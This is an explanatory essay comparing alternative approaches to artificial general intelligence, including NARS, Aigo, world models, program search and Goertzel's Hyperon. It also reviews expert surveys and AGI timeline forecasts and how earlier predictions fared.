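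Patrick Hammer, who later wrote the first version of OmegaClaw, helped turn NARS into practical software. It has monitored street cameras for unusual events, and in 2023 Ali Beikmohammadi and Sindri Magnússon found it competitive with a standard reinforcement-learning method on small games. These are minor results for nearly 40 years of work. Wang would reply that benchmarks measure what a system can do today, while he is interested in how it learns. He is consistent about this, but outsiders would still expect a system that learns well to become good at some tasks.

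Voss also thinks a general intelligence must learn immediately from each new experience, as a person can learn a fact after hearing it once. The system at his company, Aigo, stores concepts in one graph. It uses the graph to interpret each sentence and immediately adds what it has learned, without retraining. In 2023 the company told its system several hundred simple facts and then asked it questions about them. It reported scores of about 89% for its own system, 35% for Anthropic's Claude 2 and less than 1% for GPT-4. Aigo designed and ran the test itself, and GPT-4's near-zero score suggests that the test suited it very badly. Models then also had much smaller context windows than today's. Voss has sold versions of the system for customer service, which shows that it is useful in a limited field.

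### The routes compared

| Route | Role left for LLMs | How learning happens | Best public result | Resources |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LeCun's world models | Language and code | Predicting representations of video, then of the results of actions | 65–80% success at picking up and placing objects | $1.03 billion raised by AMI Labs |
| Silver's learning from experience | Possibly none | Trial and error in simulations | AlphaZero and AlphaProof, both from his time at DeepMind | $1.1 billion raised by Ineffable |
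| Sutton's Oak | None in the design | Every weight changes continually, and the agent makes its own abstractions | Continued learning over thousands of small image tasks | A new company at an early stage |
| Chollet's program search | Guidance for the search, in some versions | Saving useful pieces of programs | DreamCoder's 93% of 60 physics formulas | A small company |
| Marcus's neural-symbolic AI | One component | Networks learn, and symbols store and check | DeepMind's hybrids, though they lack most of his design | Google's, for the hybrids |
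| Bengio and Hu | A source of knowledge and proposals | Finding the shortest explanation and practising on it | Better arithmetic from 50 examples | Academic groups, and about $30 million for LawZero |
| Wang's NARS | An optional interface | Revising beliefs as evidence arrives | Street monitoring and small games | A small research group |
| Voss's cognitive AI | A tool for building the system | Adding concepts to a graph at once | Customer service, and a test by his own company | A small company |
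| Goertzel's Hyperon | One component, though a central one in OmegaClaw | Logic, evolved programs and neural networks change a shared store | Narrow results from individual parts | Tens of millions of dollars, mostly from cryptocurrency |

The tasks in the table are too different for their results to be ranked against each other. None of these systems can handle nearly as wide a range of tasks as GPT-4, let alone later models. The most impressive ones, AlphaProof and AlphaEvolve, both use a language model as a component.

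### Are the laboratories absorbing these ideas?

To a large extent, the other proposed routes are already being combined with language models. Reasoning models learn by trial and error on checkable problems, which Silver and Sutton had called for. Coding agents write candidate programs, run them and keep what works, and GPT-6 Astra built its own maze solver and notation while playing ARC-AGI-3. Lean gives language models that do mathematics the exact symbolic checker that Marcus wants. In November 2025 Google DeepMind presented SIMA 2, a game-playing agent based on Gemini that improved through its own attempts, partly in worlds generated by another of the company's models. Assran and colleagues connected their JEPA video encoder to a language model with about 8 billion parameters, and the combined system set records for its size at answering questions about videos.

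The laboratories have made much less use of the idea that a system should never stop learning. Javed mentions the coding company Cursor as a partial exception, because it updates its autocomplete model from the behaviour of many users at once. He counts this as continual learning but finds it inefficient, because one user can't teach the model something that only that user needs. Jerry Tworek, who helped build OpenAI's reasoning models before leaving to start a company, regards continual learning as one of the last missing pieces, according to The Decoder's *Deepmind veteran David Silver raises $1B seed round*.

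Leading LLMs also lack an inspectable world model of the kind Marcus or Bengio describes, and they have no abstractions that they created and tested for themselves over years of experience. Models form abstractions during training and while working on a task, but they lose the ones from a task unless a harness saves them.

How much this matters for Goertzel depends on how laboratories fill the gap. Javed says that his and Sutton's methods could work for an LLM if a developer trained it with them from scratch. Such a model would still predict text and use backpropagation, with separate step sizes and a supply of fresh random units. Goertzel expected this kind of online learning not to be enough. If such a model became as capable as a person, it would show that Sutton had correctly identified what LLMs lacked and that they could acquire it, contrary to Goertzel's view.

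## What experts forecast, and how their forecasts have fared

Most surveyed AI researchers agree with Goertzel that scaling alone probably won't produce AGI. They disagree much more about when AGI will come, partly because each survey defines it differently.

### Can current methods get there?

The Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI) surveyed its community for a March 2025 report. Of those who answered the question, 76% thought that "scaling up current AI approaches" was "unlikely" or "very unlikely" to yield AGI. Fortune (2025) presented this as support for LeCun's view that bigger LLMs won't reach human-level AI. But the question covered every current approach, and people could disagree about whether "scaling up" included the new reinforcement learning behind reasoning models.

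AAAI (2025) surveyed 475 people. About two-thirds worked mainly in universities, 19% in corporate research, and a fifth were students. Respondents could skip topics. Only 55% answered the questions on reasoning and 31% those on robots and embodiment, so the 76% may come from far fewer than 475 people. According to The Decoder's *Most AI researchers are skeptical about language models achieving AGI*, the report gives reasons much like Goertzel's, including poor long-term planning, no continual learning and no structured memory of past events.

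Cybernews, a technology news site, asked 103 authors of AI papers a similar question in October 2026, a month after the release of GPT-6 Astra. It defined AGI as a system that can do a wide range of intellectual tasks at least as well as a well-trained person, including tasks it was not trained for. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* (2026) reports that 52% thought AGI required a fundamental breakthrough, 19% thought current methods were enough, and 26% thought they might be enough.

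In the same survey, 22% said that AGI already existed, 24% expected it within two years and 19% in three to five years. If all 103 people answered both questions, at least 19 believed both that AGI needs a breakthrough and that it exists or will arrive within five years, so Goertzel's combination of views is not unusual. The sample is small, though, and even if Cybernews had chosen it at random, the 22% could be off by about eight points either way.

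### How the definition moves the date

The research group AI Impacts has asked AI researchers when they expect AI milestones since 2016. Its *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2022) defines "high-level machine intelligence" as the point at which it becomes feasible for machines to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, whether or not anyone adopts them.

Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026) gives the year by which respondents thought this had a 50% chance of happening. It was 2061 in the 2016 survey, 2059 in 2022, 2047 in 2023 and 2042 in December 2024. The largest shift came between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, before and after GPT-4's release.

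Respondents to the 2024 survey forecast that machines could take over every occupation by 2098, 56 years later than their forecast for every task. That gap is about three times as large as the change in the forecast over eight years of progress in AI. It makes little sense, because occupations consist of tasks, and machines that could do every task could do every occupation. To explain a similar gap in the 2023 survey, *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) suggests that full automation also requires businesses to deploy the technology. But the question was about when occupations would become automatable, so deployment shouldn't matter. The survey team doesn't know why the gap is so large.

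The team emailed nearly 20,000 researchers who had published at leading venues in 2023, and about 10% replied. It removed people it had invited by mistake and analysed the remaining 1,580 responses. Staff at the leading AI companies are probably under-represented, because those companies now publish less at these venues.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports forecasts from a panel that includes AI experts and superforecasters, who have unusually accurate records in forecasting tournaments. In April and May 2026, the institute asked the panel when most of its members would agree that AGI exists. To count as AGI, a commercial system would have to outperform the 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks, at no more than five times the cost of human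 labour.

The median expert gave this an 80% chance of happening before 2100 and, if it did, expected it in 2050. Half of that 80% falls by 2050, so the chance by then is roughly 40% and reaches 50% only later. Superforecasters also gave 80%, with a median year of 2047.

Users of Metaculus, a public forecasting platform, predict much earlier dates. Its weaker AGI question requires one system to pass a Turing test and two written exams, and to play an old video game. The stronger question's requirements include passing a longer conversation test with images and sound, and controlling a robot to assemble a model car.

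| Who answered, and when | What has to happen | Median date |
|---|---|---|
| AI Impacts' researchers, December 2024 | Machines can do every task better and more cheaply | 2042 |
| AI Impacts' researchers, December 2024 | Machines can take over every occupation | 2098 |
| The Forecasting Research Institute's experts, spring 2026 | Most panellists agree that a system outperforms top professionals at non-physical work | 2050, if before 2100 |
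| About 1,900 Metaculus forecasters, July 2026 | One system passes the stronger set of tests | October 2032 |
| About 1,800 Metaculus forecasters, July 2026 | One system passes the weaker set of tests | August 2028 |

These differences come partly from the definitions and partly from who made the forecasts. Metaculus users choose to take part, and people who expect AGI soon may be more likely to do so. In December 2025, the Metaculus forecast for the weaker definition of AGI was October 2027. It has since moved later, even though models have improved greatly. One possible reason is that somebody has to organise the required tests.

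The wording of a survey question can also mislead readers. In 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute described three scenarios for the speed of AI progress and asked its panellists what percentage of the panel would say, at the end of 2030, that each had come true. Someone certain that a quarter of the panel would choose the fastest scenario would answer 25%, and so would someone who saw a one-in-four chance that everybody would choose it, but only the second answer is a probability. *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey* describes how this led people to misreport the results. *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel"* (2025) adds that even the slowest scenario described something close to AGI, so anyone who expected less had no good option.

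### Who says AGI is here, and who doesn't

When OpenAI released Astra in September 2026, its president Greg Brockman hinted that the model might begin the AGI era, according to a *Bloomberg* report on Insider.gr. Nvidia's chief executive Jensen Huang said that AGI had arrived. Neither man defined the term, as the AGI Society complained. But Huang had offered a definition in March 2024, when he told an audience at Stanford University that within five years AI would pass any test people could set for it, which he would count as AGI. His claim about Astra is much easier to defend by that standard than by Goertzel's. Both men profit if people believe them, since OpenAI sells the model and Nvidia sells the chips it runs on. *Fortune* points out that predictions of imminent AGI help to justify hundreds of billions of dollars of spending on computing.

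Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, gives AGI about a 50% chance by 2030, according to *Situational awareness a two year scorecard*. In February 2026 he said that AI systems still lacked continual learning and long-term planning, and were inconsistent enough to win Olympiad medals and then fail at elementary problems. Because he sells LLMs, he has less reason to exaggerate their weaknesses than advocates of rival approaches do, so his list is useful evidence that the gaps are real.

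The dissenters also have a stake in the answer. LeCun's company AMI Labs needs investors who think LLMs will fall short, and Marcus has spent decades arguing for hybrids of neural networks and symbols. Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, said in October 2025 that AGI was about a decade away, because models still lacked continual learning and couldn't reliably do an employee's work. He was running an education company by then, so he had less to gain from either answer. His estimate is earlier than the median date in AI Impacts' survey, though he is often cited as a sceptic.

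### Goertzel's own dates

On The Jim Rutt Show in November 2023, the host recalled that Goertzel had given even odds of AGI within five years. Goertzel raised this to "Maybe 60-40", which makes AGI more likely than not by November 2028. In January 2026, he called AGI that year "possible, not probable" and gave 2027–28 as his best guess. In a 2026 debate, *Ben Goertzel Wants to Build AGI Even FASTER*, Shapira lists Goertzel's date as 2029, a year or two later than the January guess. All of these dates are still in the future.

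In a 2006 talk, Goertzel argued that a positive singularity, a transformation of the world by superhuman AI, could be ten years away "if we really, really try", and he used nearly the same phrase as a book title in 2014. Nothing like it had happened by 2016, but the forecast is nearly impossible to prove wrong because Goertzel can say that nobody made the necessary effort. His recent dates are a fairer test because they don't depend on how hard people try.

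Despite his doubts about LLMs, Goertzel expects AGI soon because he thinks progress in LLMs helps other designs. He told Rutt that large companies were racing to build AGI. He also argued that AI only has to advance quickly in a few critical places. Coding agents have strengthened this argument since then, because a small team can now build and test software much faster.

However, if his core AGI hypothesis is right and building general intelligence is a different kind of task, rapid progress in LLMs gives only indirect evidence about how quickly anyone will build AGI. In the same interview he said researchers still have to run many experiments and understand the results, and that they can do only some of this in parallel. He also benefits financially when people expect his approach to succeed soon.

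### Does a missing breakthrough mean a long wait?

Scott Alexander also thinks AGI could come soon even if LLMs stall. His rule of thumb gives a 50% chance of another invention as important as the transformer within nine years.

The best reply is that AGI may need more than one such invention. Suppose that it needs $k$ of them, and that researchers look for all of them at once and find each one independently. Under Alexander's rule, the chance that they have found them all within $t$ years is

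$$\left(\frac{t}{t+9}\right)^k$$

This reaches 50% after about 22 years for two inventions and about 35 years for three. But if the missing pieces are more like human feedback and long reasoning, which Alexander dates to 2022 and 2024, two more might take only about four years. The answer therefore depends on two unknowns, how many pieces are missing and how hard each one is to find.

Goertzel wants new representations, a lasting memory of experience, and a way to control logical inference, which his team has sought for decades without success. These are hard problems, and someone who agreed with him about all of them would have reason to expect AGI later than he does.

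A new design may also take time to mature. GPT-4 came nearly six years after the transformer. Alexander expects laboratories to use their existing computers for a new design, but this would shorten the delay only if the computers suited the design. Today's AI chips are built for the large, regular calculations that neural networks use, and searching an Atomspace is much less regular.

This means that the claim "LLMs are not enough" can't by itself support an early or a late date for AGI, and none of this evidence shows that AGI is far away.

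### How the forecasts have done

Forecasts of AI test scores have often been too low. In 2021, the researcher Jacob Steinhardt had professional forecasters predict the best AI score on the MATH competition problems by June 2022. They expected about 13%, and the actual score was 50%. In a 2022 tournament run by the Forecasting Research Institute, superforecasters gave AI a 2.3% chance of reaching gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and experts in the field gave it 8.6%. LLMs reached that standard in July 2025.

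The same happened with METR's time horizons in 2026. In the spring survey, the Forecasting Research Institute's median expert expected the longest 80% horizon to rise from 1.5 hours when the survey began to 3.4 hours at the end of the year. On 8 May, while the survey was still open, METR published a figure of 3 hours and 6 minutes for Claude Mythos Preview. In an earlier survey, *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025), experts gave a 60% chance that AI would help to solve a Millennium Prize problem by 2040. If OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof holds, AI helped to solve one about a year after that survey.

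Sceptics have made similar mistakes about particular abilities. In January 2022, LeCun said that no model trained only on text, even a "GPT-5000", would learn that an object on a table moves when someone pushes the table. ChatGPT could answer questions about this by the end of that year. In March 2022, a year before GPT-4 was released, Marcus published an essay called "Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall".

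Predictions of general intelligence, by contrast, have been too early. In 1965 Herbert Simon, one of the founders of AI, wrote that within 20 years machines would be able to do any work a person could do. In April 2024 Elon Musk said that AI would probably be smarter than the smartest person by the end of 2025. He has since moved the date to the end of 2026, according to *Situational awareness a two year scorecard*. In December 2024, after the release of o1, the OpenAI employee Vahid Kazemi wrote that the company had already achieved AGI, by which he meant a system better than most people at most tasks. But models at the time could not reliably finish a few hours of office work without help.

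Even forecasters who follow AI closely change their dates with the news. *A visualization of changing AGI timelines* (2026) shows how several forecasters tracked by FutureSearch changed theirs, using a definition of AGI based on automating most purely cognitive work. In 2023 and 2024 the forecasters moved their dates earlier, and in 2025 they mostly moved them later. Everyone who changed their date between January and April 2026 moved it earlier again. These forecasters also use much of the same evidence. *Q2.5 2026 timelines update* (2026) explains that one prominent forecasting model originally relied on METR's time horizons to predict when AI would replace human programmers. Agreement among such forecasts is therefore weaker evidence than it would be if each forecaster had different data.

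A good record of forecasting benchmark scores doesn't show that someone can predict AGI. Nobody has a record of predicting AGI, and people can forecast test scores correctly but badly misjudge practical effects. Before METR's 2025 trial, economists and machine-learning researchers predicted that AI would cut the time experienced programmers took per task by almost 40%, but the programmers took 19% longer with AI.
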